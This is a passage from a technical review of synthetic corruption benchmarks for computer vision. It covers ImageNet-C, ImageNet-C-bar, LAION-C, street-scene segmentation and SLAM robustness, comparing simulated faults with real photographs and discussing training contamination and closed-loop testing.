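| ResNet-152, a larger network | 21.7 | 58 | 54.3 |

Basart's separate blur figures for ResNet-152 average 72, not 58. They match the model's corruption errors relative to AlexNet, which suggests that someone copied them from the wrong table and that 58 is correct.

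The model with the best result, trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, had a slightly higher error rate than ResNet-50 on clean images but a 7-point lower error rate on real blur, so accuracy on clean images can't explain its result. Across all ten models, error rates on simulated and real blur have a correlation of 0.87.

The table also shows that ImageNet-C's blur tests predicted real blur error well among models with similar clean accuracy. Without the adversarially trained model, whose clean error is far higher than the others', the correlation with real blur error is 0.94 for simulated blur error and 0.25 for clean error. Including that one model raises the correlation for clean error to 0.94 and lowers the correlation for simulated blur error below that.

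The simulated tests predicted the size of the improvement much less accurately. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error by 20 percentage points on simulated blur but by only 7 on real blur. Small differences in rank also mean little. AugMix was 4 points better than ResNet-152 on simulated blur and 0.1 points worse on real blur, a difference of one photograph in 1,000.

Nine of the ten models are versions of the same network, so the result may not hold for a more varied group. The photographs have no sharp versions, and nobody recorded how strong the blur was or whether movement or poor focus caused it. Hendrycks and colleagues call their results a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, which goes too far. The blurry photographs support simulated blur tests but provide no evidence about noise, compression or fog.

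### Natural shifts and sensor faults

The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of change. None of Taori's seven comparisons isolates a camera fault. An object photographed from an unusual angle can be sharp, for example, so coping well with blur does not necessarily help a model recognise it. Human reviewers removed very blurry frames from the video sets, which made them fairer tests of recognition but worse tests of whether simulated blur predicts the effects of real blur.

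Hendrycks and colleagues found the same division in their own data. They trained classifiers on pictures of shopfronts from Google Street View, then changed either the camera or the country. ResNet-50's error rate was 27.2 percent with the newer camera used in training, 28.6 percent with an older camera and 56.7 percent in France. With AugMix, the rates were 26.6, 28.0 and 55.4 percent. Changing the camera raised the error rate so little that a robustness method had almost nothing to correct. Changing the country raised it much more, but corruption training is not designed to teach a model how shopfronts look in another country.

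Some results from the YouTube frames also fit this explanation. ResNet-50 became 6.3 points more accurate on them after training with JPEG compression, and 4.0 points more accurate after training with Gaussian noise. YouTube compresses its videos, so these frames may have some of the same damage as the simulated images, although Taori and colleagues did not test this. The gains did not carry over consistently to the other natural shifts.

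The choice of models also affects the correlation. Hendrycks and colleagues also built ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects. When Taori and colleagues added it to their study, robustness on ImageNet-R had a correlation of 0.35 with corruption robustness, but the correlation was 0.76 among models with robustness methods other than adversarial training. The two groups could therefore have disagreed even if they had used the same photographs.

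### Choosing more predictive corruptions

If some corruptions are better predictors than others, a designer could try to select them. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) started from 40 candidates and calculated an overlap score for every pair. The score measures how much training on one corruption helps with the other. Each corruption then had 40 scores, and a clustering program grouped corruptions with similar scores into six categories. Five of them roughly correspond to spatial changes, blur, lighting, fine-grained damage and colour, and the sixth is a mixture.

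To check the categories, they measured how much accuracy 21 models lost under each corruption. The average correlation between these losses was 0.67 for corruptions in the same category and 0.10 for corruptions in different categories.

They next generated thousands of benchmarks by drawing corruptions at random from the categories. They compared each model's loss on these benchmarks with its loss on five real test sets: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a collection of sketches. Three features made a benchmark more predictive:

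- *More categories.* With six corruptions in total, the average correlation was 0.668 for benchmarks drawn from two categories and 0.716 for those drawn from six.
- *Equal representation.* Among benchmarks with 12 corruptions, the correlation fell from 0.740 when every category had two corruptions to 0.680 in the most unbalanced group.
- *More corruptions.* With all six categories equally represented, increasing the number per category from one to three raised the correlation from 0.716 to 0.748.

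The better of two existing benchmarks, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, reached 0.702. Both predicted losses on ImageNetV2 better than the new benchmarks did, with correlations of 0.857 and 0.920 against 0.785. Laugros and colleagues could not explain this exception.

An improvement from 0.702 to 0.748 is small for a study of 21 models. Both of the losses being compared are also calculated by subtracting accuracy on altered images from the same clean accuracy. A model with high clean accuracy can therefore show large losses on both tests even if its accuracies on them are unrelated. Laugros and colleagues say their models have comparable clean accuracy, but the networks range from ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram photographs. In Taori's tests, networks of these types scored about 70 and 84 percent.

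The selection rules are also tuned to sketches, renditions and odd viewpoints. A designer who wants to predict failures of a particular camera could use the same procedure, but would need to replace the five real test sets with photographs showing that camera's faults. Balanced categories might then be a poor choice.

### Weather and darkness in street scenes

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel as road, person, car and so on. The models had been trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken in ordinary weather. They tested each model on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions applied, and on ACDC, a set of real street photographs in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The score was mean intersection over union. For each class, this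 is the area that both the prediction and the label assign to the class, divided by the area that either assigns to it. The results are then averaged over the classes.

| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Simulated frost predicted results in real fog better than simulated fog did. The low correlation between simulated and real fog is not surprising, because ImageNet-C's fog is a random cloud texture that ignores distance. Its frost is a picture of ice laid over the scene, which may happen to hide information similar to what real fog hides. The correlation for fog could also be low because the models had similar scores in real fog, as they did on ImageNetV2.

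Comparing the brightness corruption with night-time images may not be a fair test of simulation. The usual ImageNet-C code for this corruption brightens every pixel. If Agnihotri and colleagues used that code unchanged, they compared overexposed daytime pictures with night-time ones. Even the raw-image method of simulating dim light would leave out headlights, street lamps and their reflections.

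The evidence is too limited to support the paper's conclusion, based on the overall figure, that researchers do not need to photograph real bad conditions. The study used only severity level 3, because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. ACDC covers weather and darkness but has no separate test of blur, sensor noise or compression. The analysis also compares raw scores without adjusting for performance on clean images, so much of the correlation could arise because some models are better in general. Researchers could use ACDC's matching views of the same places in good conditions to separate the drop in each model's score caused by weather from the drop caused by unfamiliar streets.

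Many of the models are also close relatives. The paper lists 26 combinations of network and segmentation method for Cityscapes, of which six are sizes of SegFormer and five are sizes of InternImage. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty of a correlation is to convert it to

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

and convert the ends of the interval back. With 26 independent models, a correlation of 0.759 has a 95 percent interval from 0.53 to 0.89. If models from the same family behave so similarly that there are really only about seven independent cases, the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.96. The truth probably lies between these extremes. Testing more sizes of SegFormer would make the first interval narrower without adding much evidence.

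### Predicting failures on recaptured photographs

The recapture datasets allow a closer comparison, because software can corrupt the same pictures that were displayed or printed and then photographed. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei and colleagues applied nine simulated corruptions to the original files, each at severity levels 2 and 4. For each of 44 classifiers, they averaged the probability given to the correct answer across the 18 corrupted versions of a picture. They took a low average as a sign that the classifier would probably misclassify a photograph of that picture.

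Someone with time to photograph only a fifth of the pictures could use such a ranking to choose the riskiest ones. The table shows the share of all failures that this would find, counting only pictures that the model classified correctly in their original form. It covers mild capture conditions, meaning those where the models' average accuracy was at least 40 percent.

| How the pictures were ranked | Failures found, screen (%) | Failures found, print (%) |
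|---|---|---|
| Average over 18 simulated corruptions | 67 | 45 |
| Average over 18 geometric and brightness changes | 60 | 37 |
| Confidence on the original file | 58 | 36 |
| Random choice | 20 | 20 |

Simulated corruptions found about 9 more failures in every 100 than clean confidence did, though clean confidence takes far less computing. The corruptions also did better than the other 18 changes, so the gain did not come only from running the model more often. But the two sets of changes differ in strength as well as type, so the corruptions may have done better partly because they were stronger.

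A simulated test can identify fragile pictures as well as difficult classes. Scores from simulated corruptions had an area under the ROC curve of 85 for the screen and 80 for prints. When Wei and colleagues swapped the scores between pictures of the same class, these values fell to 55 and 58, not far above the 50 expected from guessing.

Under the extreme print conditions, the area was 51, close to what guessing would give. The models' average accuracy there was below 20 percent, so they were likely to get nearly any picture wrong. Pictures are also hard to rank when the photographs of them are almost black, because the remaining differences between the photographs depend little on how recognisable the originals were.

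In an appendix, Wei and colleagues tested whether simulated results help to predict a model's accuracy under the mild conditions. They divided the classifiers into ten groups of related models, fitted a prediction formula to nine groups, and applied it to the tenth. They repeated this for every group, so the formula was never fitted to close relatives of the models it was tested on.

| Information used | Average prediction error, screen (points) | Average prediction error, print (points) |
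|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy only | 4.87 | 6.62 |
| Clean accuracy, simulated results and confidence measures | 2.69 | 3.03 |

This result directly addresses Taori's question because it measures how much simulated tests add to clean accuracy as a predictor. They appear to add a good deal for camera settings and lighting, though some of the gain may come from the confidence measures, which include confidence on clean images. Including measures of change in each picture's answer and confidence reduced the print error further, to 2.25 points, but did not help for the screen.

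The formula needs real recapture results from other models before it can predict a new model's results, so simulation reduces the photography needed but doesn't replace it. Its data also came from one type of camera and one way of mounting the prints, and the print results are known to depend heavily on the set-up. With an average error of around 3 points, the formula can help spot a model that will do badly, but it isn't precise enough to choose between two models that are a point apart.

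### How a high correlation can hide a wrong choice

Most people who use a benchmark want to pick one model, and a correlation over all the models can be a poor guide to whether they will pick the right one. Suppose a company tests six models:

| Model | Accuracy on simulated corruptions (%) | Accuracy on real photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 48 |
| C | 50 | 57 |
| D | 60 | 66 |
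| E | 70 | 78 |
| F | 72 | 71 |

The correlation is 0.98, and only the top two models, E and F, are in the wrong order. The company therefore chooses F, which makes 29 mistakes in every 100 real photographs, over E, which makes 22. The correlation is high mostly because it includes models A, B and C, which nobody would consider buying. Among D, E and F alone, it is 0.71.

The cost of the mistake is called *regret*, the real accuracy of the best available model minus that of the model the benchmark selects:

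$$\text{regret}=\max_f\,p(f)-p(f^*),\qquad f^*=\arg\max_f\,s(f)$$

Here the regret is 78 − 71, or 7 points. Regret can be small even when a ranking looks unreliable. In Basart's results, choosing by simulated blur between ResNet-152 and the versions of ResNet-50 with pretraining, AugMix or DeepAugment leads to AugMix. It comes third of the four on real blur, but its error rate is only 0.2 points above the best, so the regret is 0.2 points. Choosing among all ten models in the same way leads to the best one on real blur, and the regret is zero.

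Regret depends on which models are on the list, so researchers should calculate it for many realistic shortlists. They should also keep related models together when estimating uncertainty, as Wei and colleagues did. The company in the example could use the simulated test to rule out A, B and C, then photograph real scenes to compare the rest. If one of E and F is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the photographs, the gap measured on 400 labelled photographs would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, small enough to detect a 7-point difference.

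## Models that were trained on the tested corruptions

The faults in ImageNet-C must be new to a classifier for a good score to show that it can handle unforeseen faults. If a model has trained on thousands of noisy pictures, its score under noise shows how well it learned to handle noise, and is much weaker evidence of how it will handle faults it hasn't trained on.

Test corruptions can enter a model's training in three ways. Developers may add them to the training images, although the ImageNet-C paper discourages this. They may use augmentations (random changes to training images) that happen to resemble the corruptions. Or they may train on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, many of which are blurred or badly compressed.

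### Direct training

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks on distorted photographs of 16 kinds of object. A network trained on one distortion easily beat people on that distortion, but the improvement rarely carried over to others. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. Training on either one left accuracy on the other close to the 6 percent expected from guessing, even though the two look similar to people.

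Training on more distortions did not solve the problem. Two further networks were each trained on every distortion except one of these two kinds of noise. Both did well on the eight distortions used in their training but scored only 11 to 14 percent on the missing noise, where a specialised network scored above 70 percent. Both would have appeared highly robust on a benchmark made up of only those eight distortions.

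Laugros and colleagues found much better transfer among ImageNet-C's three kinds of noise than Geirhos and colleagues found in their study. Several differences between the studies might explain this. For example, Geirhos and colleagues added uniform noise to grey pictures with contrast cut to 30 percent, which makes the task harder. Researchers therefore have to measure case by case whether training on one kind of noise helps with another.

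### Augmentations that resemble the test

A model may have seen something similar to a test corruption during training even if that corruption was left out. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on small images with various augmentations, none of which was motion blur. Geometric augmentations, such as sideways shifts, still made the networks much better at handling motion blur, while colour changes did not help. The training method sometimes overlaid several altered copies of a picture, and overlaid shifted copies look like blur.

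To measure such resemblance, they ran images through a network trained without any of the augmentations under study and recorded the output *f̂* of its last hidden layer. They represented an image change *t* by the average shift it causes in that output:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

The *minimal sample distance* between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

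$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

where *A* is a set of 100,000 random samples from the augmentation method and *c* stands for random versions of the corruption. The formula uses the closest sample instead of the average because networks can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until that noise had almost disappeared from the mixture.

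They then tested all 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks tended to make fewer mistakes on a corruption when their training augmentations were more similar to it. Some similarities are easy to overlook. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to a square part of each picture, was close to glass blur, probably because glass blur shuffles pixels at random.

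### ImageNet-C-bar

If models gain on ImageNet-C because their training augmentations resemble its corruptions, the gains should shrink on corruptions that look different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten farthest from ImageNet-C in the same feature space, calling the set ImageNet-C-bar. It includes sparkles, concentric waves and a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture. They matched its difficulty to that of ImageNet-C for an ordinary ResNet-50, and fixed the selection procedure before looking at results for any special augmentation.

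The table shows error rates, where lower is better, and the improvement over ordinary training in percentage points.

| Training method | Error, ImageNet-C (%) | Error, C-bar (%) | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Images restyled as artworks | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
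| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix kept about 60 percent of its gain on the new set and Patch Gaussian kept only an eighth. Almost all of that eighth came from one new kind of noise. Without that noise and the checkerboard corruption, Patch Gaussian's error was 57.2 percent, compared with 57.4 percent for ordinary training. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix kept more than half of its gain, so broad augmentation seems to provide some robustness that carries over to new corruptions.

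To check whether the new set was simply harder for any robust model, Mintun and colleagues tested five models whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation. The models' errors changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points, with no consistent rise. The distance measure is imperfect, though, because it placed the new noise on which Patch Gaussian did well far from impulse noise, although the two are similar in concept.

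### Web-scale training data

Models such as CLIP learn from pictures that nobody has checked for quality. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web pictures, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms. They easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage.

Finding such pictures does not prove that they made the models robust. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that training on web pictures without their captions gave almost the same effective robustness as CLIP's method, so the pictures matter more than the captions.

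In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024) compared a CLIP model trained on 400 million real pictures with one trained on 371 million computer-generated ones. Under ten simulated corruptions, the model trained on real pictures kept 67 percent of its clean accuracy, and the other kept 43 percent. They attribute the difference to noise and blur in the real pictures, which generated pictures lack. But generated pictures also differ in texture and variety, so the comparison is only indirect evidence for this explanation. On ImageNet-C corruptions, training on a mixture of real and generated pictures gave a relative robustness of 52 percent, the same as training on an equal number of real pictures, while generated pictures alone gave 31 percent. This fits the finding that networks can learn from a small share of relevant examples. A direct test would remove the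 degraded pictures from a web collection and retrain the model on the rest.

However, a model can still handle a fault poorly after seeing it in training. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) found that resampling and geometric distortions caused the largest losses in vision-language models, even though resized pictures are common on the web.

### LAION-C and saturation

Li and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests unseen conditions for web-trained models. Their replacement, LAION-C, applies six distortions chosen to be rare even on the web:

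- *Mosaic* replaces the squares of a grid with small photographs of similar average colour.
- *Glitched* shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates the colour channels.
- *Vertical lines* redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- *Geometric shapes* covers it with up to 1,000 overlapping shapes.
- *Stickers* pastes on up to 1,200 patches from other photographs.
- *Luminance checkerboard* brightens and darkens alternate squares.

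LAION-C applies each distortion at five levels to 4,368 photographs in 16 broad classes. Li and colleagues checked how unusual the distorted images are with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two collections of images by their features in a trained network. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C.

A benchmark is *saturated* when strong models score so similarly that it no longer separates them. Strong models' scores levelled off on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C but still varied widely on LAION-C. The two benchmarks also rank models differently. Among 40 models that scored at least 60 percent on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, so about one pair of models in six changes order between the benchmarks.

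Li and colleagues also report a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on other benchmarks, for nine models trained on LAION data. The 27 points probably overstate the differences between models, since the four of these models with listed overall scores range only from 36 to 57 percent. The figure presumably also includes differences between severity levels.

Saturation is also uneven across corruptions. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests ways of steering a model's internal representations, found that only Gaussian and shot noise lowered accuracy consistently across its models. A high average on ImageNet-C can therefore hide a remaining weakness to noise.

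### People and models on distorted images

*A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017) found that people recognised blurred and noisy pictures better than networks did, even when the networks were fine-tuned on those distortions. A year later, Geirhos and colleagues trained networks from scratch on distorted pictures, and these networks outperformed people, but only on the distortions they were trained on. On LAION-C, the best models match or outperform people on distortions that were probably absent from their training data.

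The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five levels.

| Distortion | EVA-G | EVA02-L | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 28.0 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | 53.6 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 18.8 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | 70.8 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 20.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 97.2 | 93.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 23.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
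| Geometric shapes | 81.0 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 21.2 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 7.0 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| All six | 67.5 | 66.8 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 19.9 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

The 19 participants saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. Each person appears to have judged only two of the distortions, with 300 pictures of each, so the "best person" column combines different people. With 300 pictures, chance typically moves a score by about 3 points. This makes it hard to tell whether the best person or the best model did better on mosaic, vertical lines and glitched pictures, and the models' clear lead comes from the other three distortions.

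That lead may not reflect better recognition of the objects themselves. At the strongest level, shapes and stickers cover more than 90 percent of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models use whatever background remains visible. Models and people also tend to fail on different pictures. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and newer multimodal models appear to have no published LAION-C scores, so the table doesn't show how well current models would do.

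### When exposure matters

LAION-C tests whether a model can handle strange distortions, but these bear little resemblance to real faults. One of them turns a scene into a mosaic of tiny photographs, which no camera does. ImageNet-C's noise and blur are closer to what cameras produce, so they probably appear in the training data of web-trained models.

The better test depends on the claim it is meant to support. If a doorbell-camera company claims that its detector works on noisy night pictures, it makes sense to train the detector on noise. A noise test on new pictures then measures what the customer needs, as long as the simulated noise resembles the camera's. The same score is misleading if the company claims that the detector will cope with unforeseen faults, because the detector was trained on the fault being tested.

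Suppose the detector is right on 80 percent of frames with familiar faults and 15 percent of frames with new ones. If new faults make up 2 percent of the degraded frames, accuracy on degraded frames is 78.7 percent, which a test on familiar faults predicts well. If a new lens or a different climate raises that share to 30 percent, accuracy falls to 60.5 percent.

Corruptions can also remain informative after they have appeared in a model's training data. Wei and colleagues tested 44 classifiers, including some trained on images with text, as CLIP is. Simulated corruptions helped to predict which pictures the classifiers would fail on after recapture, and under a second scoring rule they still predicted this better, on average, than geometric and brightness changes did. But Wei and colleagues did not aim to compare web-trained models with others, so exposure may weaken the prediction for some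 web-trained models.

ImageNet-C leaves out some realistic faults, such as the plain square that Laugros and colleagues placed over part of the picture, much like dirt on a lens. AugMix lowered the mean corruption error by 15 points on the benchmark's noise, blur and pixelation but brought no improvement on the partly covered pictures. Smears from lost video packets and the slant caused by a rolling shutter are other possible examples. The training data of web-trained models may include these faults too, though probably less often than blur.

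### Learning the simulator instead of the fault

Training on a simulated fault can teach a model to handle only that simulation. Ford and colleagues tested a noise-trained classifier that lost most of its advantage on ImageNet-C's stored files. Digital augmentation did not help ResNet-50 on the photographs in ImageNet-ES.

Simulated blur and low light carry the same risk. Sayed and Brostow point out that ImageNet-C and its COCO counterpart contain only straight-line motion blur, so training on it includes no examples of the crooked blur caused by a shaking hand. According to *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026), earlier physics-based augmentations for low light worked only on sRGB images and lacked a full Poisson-Gaussian noise model. Training on real images does not remove the problem, because networks trained on blur from one camera can perform poorly on images from another.

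Training on crude simulation sometimes works well, however. *Self-supervised blur detection from synthetically blurred scenes* (2019) trained a network on simple, quickly computed blur, and the network learned to outline blurred areas in real photographs. That task may depend more on where detail is missing than on the exact shape of the blur streaks. In *Enhancement of 3D Camera Synthetic Training Data with Noise Models* (2024), a network for 3D cameras did best on real data when its training noise was 1.25 times as strong as the measured noise. The paper suggests that the extra noise compensated for types of noise that the simulation left out. Simulated faults that match real ones exactly are therefore not always best for training, although a faithful test needs them.

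Researchers can detect this kind of overfitting by testing the trained model on the same fault from a second simulator and on physical captures of that fault. If the gain appears only with the first simulator, the model has learned features specific to that simulator.

### Safeguards

The table compares safeguards against the three ways in which models meet test corruptions.

| Safeguard | Direct training | Similar augmentations | Web data |
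|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing augmentations | Reveals it, if the list is complete | Helps if someone measures the similarity | Does not reveal what the pictures contain |
| Changing the corruption's parameters | Catches models fitted to narrow settings | Weak | Weak, because the web contains many strengths |
| Holding out a whole family of corruptions | Works | Works only if no augmentation resembles the family | Requires filtering the data and retraining |
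| Using new, dissimilar distortions | Works until developers train on them | Works if the similarity measure is reliable | Works while such pictures remain rare |

Changing parameters is easy, but it is the weakest of the four approaches. A model trained on many blur lengths would probably handle a new length between them. New settings are more useful when they change the structure of the fault, for example by replacing straight blur paths with crooked ones.

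Holding out a single corruption is often not enough, because the training data may still include a similar one. Mintun and colleagues compare corruption types to the examples in an ordinary dataset. Fifteen types make a very small dataset, so they recommend separate sets of dissimilar corruptions for tuning and for the final test. ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions are too similar to the main 15 to meet this standard.

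Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) combine two of these safeguards in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*. They leave the test sets' noise types out of their noise augmentation to avoid training directly on them. They also test on small-image versions of both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar, which helps to show whether the gains depend on the training augmentations resembling the test corruptions.

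An overlap score of zero with the training corruptions would confirm that a held-out family is separate. Computing the scores for ImageNet-C took Laugros and colleagues 30 training runs and two weeks on one graphics processor, even with only 100 classes. Repeating this with web-scale models would take far too much compute. The minimal sample distance requires only one trained network, but it also requires a list of augmentations to sample from, which a web collection doesn't have.

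New distortions stop being a useful test once developers train on them. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on images with LAION-C's distortions, its average accuracy rose from 57 to 88 percent. They did this to show that the distorted images still contained enough information to classify, and they ask others to train on the benchmark only for analysis. An evaluator could instead keep some distortions private and replace them regularly, but would have to retest older models each time to keep the scores comparable.

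## Video, robots and driving systems

A classifier's answer to one photograph has no effect on the next, but a robot's output makes it move, which changes the next picture. In this second arrangement, called a *closed loop*, a fault can last for minutes, small errors can add up, and the robot's speed affects how blurred its pictures are.

### Faults that last longer than a frame

The simplest way to corrupt a video is to draw new random numbers for each frame, but this can make a test too easy. Averaging 16 frames of a still scene cuts independent noise to a quarter of its strength, but leaves a scratch or a stuck pixel unchanged. Independent blackouts can also be too easy. If a test blanks each frame independently with a probability of 10 percent, the chance that any given ten frames in a row are all black is one in ten billion, whereas a loose cable can blank 30 frames in one second.

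Corrupting each frame independently can also make a test too harsh. Frost that changes position in every frame creates movement that no real lens produces, and software that compares frames may register it as movement in the scene.

Lasting faults matter because errors accumulate. Suppose a fault makes a system misjudge a robot's turning by 0.01 degrees per frame. If the errors are random, they partly cancel, and after 900 frames the heading is typically off by 0.01 × √900, or 0.3 degrees. If they are all in the same direction, the heading is off by 9 degrees, and after another 100 metres the estimated position is about 16 metres to one side of the robot's true position.

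Long tasks give errors more time to build up. In *StableVLA* (2026), level 4 motion blur cut a robot policy's success rate from 96 to 69 percent on one set of tasks, but from 93 to 10 percent on a set of long tasks. The two sets also contain different scenes and objects, so length may not be the only reason for the larger drop.

A benchmark has to specify how long each fault lasts. *PEAfowl* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, gives each camera one random calibration error and keeps it for the whole trial, as if someone had knocked the mount. Simulating vibration requires an error that changes from frame to frame, and *RoboPRO* (2026) criticises earlier robot benchmarks for leaving out this kind of error.

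### Exposure and speed

Cameras and robots also react to bad conditions. The turning camera from the section on motion blur left a 16-pixel streak with a 1/60-second exposure. In a quarter of the light, automatic exposure might lengthen this to 1/15 second, which would keep the picture as bright but stretch the streak to 64 pixels. Software that only darkens the frame produces a dark, sharp picture instead. If the robot slowed to a quarter of its turning speed, the streak would shrink back to 16 pixels.

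Most robot benchmarks do not link motion blur to the robot's speed. *NavTrust* uses a fixed intensity value for its motion blur, and *RobustVLA* (2025) uses an ordinary Gaussian blur under the name "motion blur". In such a test, a robot that slows down in poor light does not get sharper images, and may lose points for running out of time.

### RobustSpring: consistency across time, stereo and depth

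*RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for three tasks that compare images. *Optical flow* estimates how far each pixel moves between frames, *stereo matching* estimates distance from two cameras side by side, and *scene flow* estimates movement in 3D. The researchers applied 20 corruptions to 2,000 images from Spring, a set of computer-generated stereo videos, and made 16 of the corruptions consistent in at least one way.

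| Consistency | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The fault changes smoothly between frames | Frost keeps a coherent pattern on one lens |
| Stereo | Both cameras undergo the same change | Both pictures brighten equally |
| Depth | The fault has a place in the 3D scene | A snowflake appears at the correct position in each view |

The simulated motion blur averages each pixel along its estimated path to the next frame, so slower movement produces less blur. This matches a shutter that stays open for the whole interval between frames, but cameras in good light expose for only part of it.

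The four noise corruptions are not consistent from frame to frame, because the software generates new noise for every image. This is correct for shot noise but wrong for damaged pixels, which impulse noise often represents, since a damaged pixel stays in the same place.

The benchmark scores stability instead of accuracy. For optical flow, the score is the average distance, in pixels, between a model's predictions *f* on the clean image *I* and on the corrupted image *I*ᶜ:

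$$R=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}\big\lVert f_i(I)-f_i(I^c)\big\rVert$$

where Ω is the set of pixels. Lower is better. As with flip probability, a model that never changes its answer gets a perfect zero, so Oei and colleagues publish accuracy alongside it.

Rain and snow dominate the average. FlowNet2 came eighth of nine optical-flow models, with an average of 7.0 pixels, but without rain and snow its average falls to 2.0 pixels and it ranks second. Some of this error could be legitimate, because falling snow really moves. But rain also disturbed the models' estimates for the background. When Oei and colleagues excluded all the pixels that rain had altered, about 90 percent of the image, the scores for rain changed by at most 5 percent.

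The benchmark was checked against real images using the noisiest tenth of the frames in KITTI, a set of recordings from a car. Models that resisted simulated noise also tended to resist real noise, with one exception. This supports only the noise tests, which are the ones without any consistency. The real noise was also much weaker, at an estimated 2.4 to 3.5 brightness levels, compared with about 29 for the simulated Gaussian noise. The main experiments do not compare consistent corruptions with independent ones, so they do not show how much consistency changes the ranking.

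### Tracking a camera through a damaged video

*Visual SLAM* (simultaneous localization and mapping) estimates a camera's path while building a map of its surroundings. Each new position depends on earlier ones, so the effects of a fault can outlast the fault. In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper tested three systems that use a single camera:

- ORB-SLAM2 matches distinctive points chosen by hand-written rules. It corrects its path when it recognises a place it has visited before.
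- DPVO follows small image patches with a neural network. It has no such correction, so it estimates the path without keeping a global map.
- DROID-SLAM matches points across the whole image with a neural network and repeatedly adjusts the entire path.

One benchmark contains 115 corrupted versions of a single KITTI recording. They come from 23 corruptions, each applied at five severity levels: 13 image-space effects, such as noise and blur; seven geometry-aware effects, such as fog and low light; and three combinations.

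Their scoring first asks whether a system returns a path at all. Otherwise, a system that gave up on the hardest videos would get a better average error than one that kept going. For systems that do return a path, the *absolute position error* (APE) is

$$\mathrm{APE}=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert p_i-S(\hat p_i)\rVert^2}$$

where *p* is the true position and *p̂* the estimated one. *S* shifts, rotates and rescales the estimated path to fit the true one as well as possible, because a single camera can't determine absolute scale. A second measure, relative pose error, compares movement over short stretches.

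| Type of corruption | ORB-SLAM2 returned a usable path | DPVO had lower APE than DROID-SLAM |
|---|---|---|
| Image-space | 37 of 63 runs | 30 of 43 comparisons |
| Geometry-aware | 15 of 23 runs | 0 of 33 comparisons |
| Compound | 10 of 15 runs | 1 of 15 comparisons |

ORB-SLAM2 returned no usable path under Gaussian noise, impulse noise or snow at any recorded level. The two neural systems, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, always returned a path, but its error often exceeded 100 metres. A wrong path can be more dangerous for a robot than no path, because lost tracking can trigger a switch to another sensor, while a smooth but wrong path gives no warning. However, the neural systems were already inaccurate on clean video, where median errors across 11 recordings were 65 metres for DPVO and 82 metres for DROID-SLAM.

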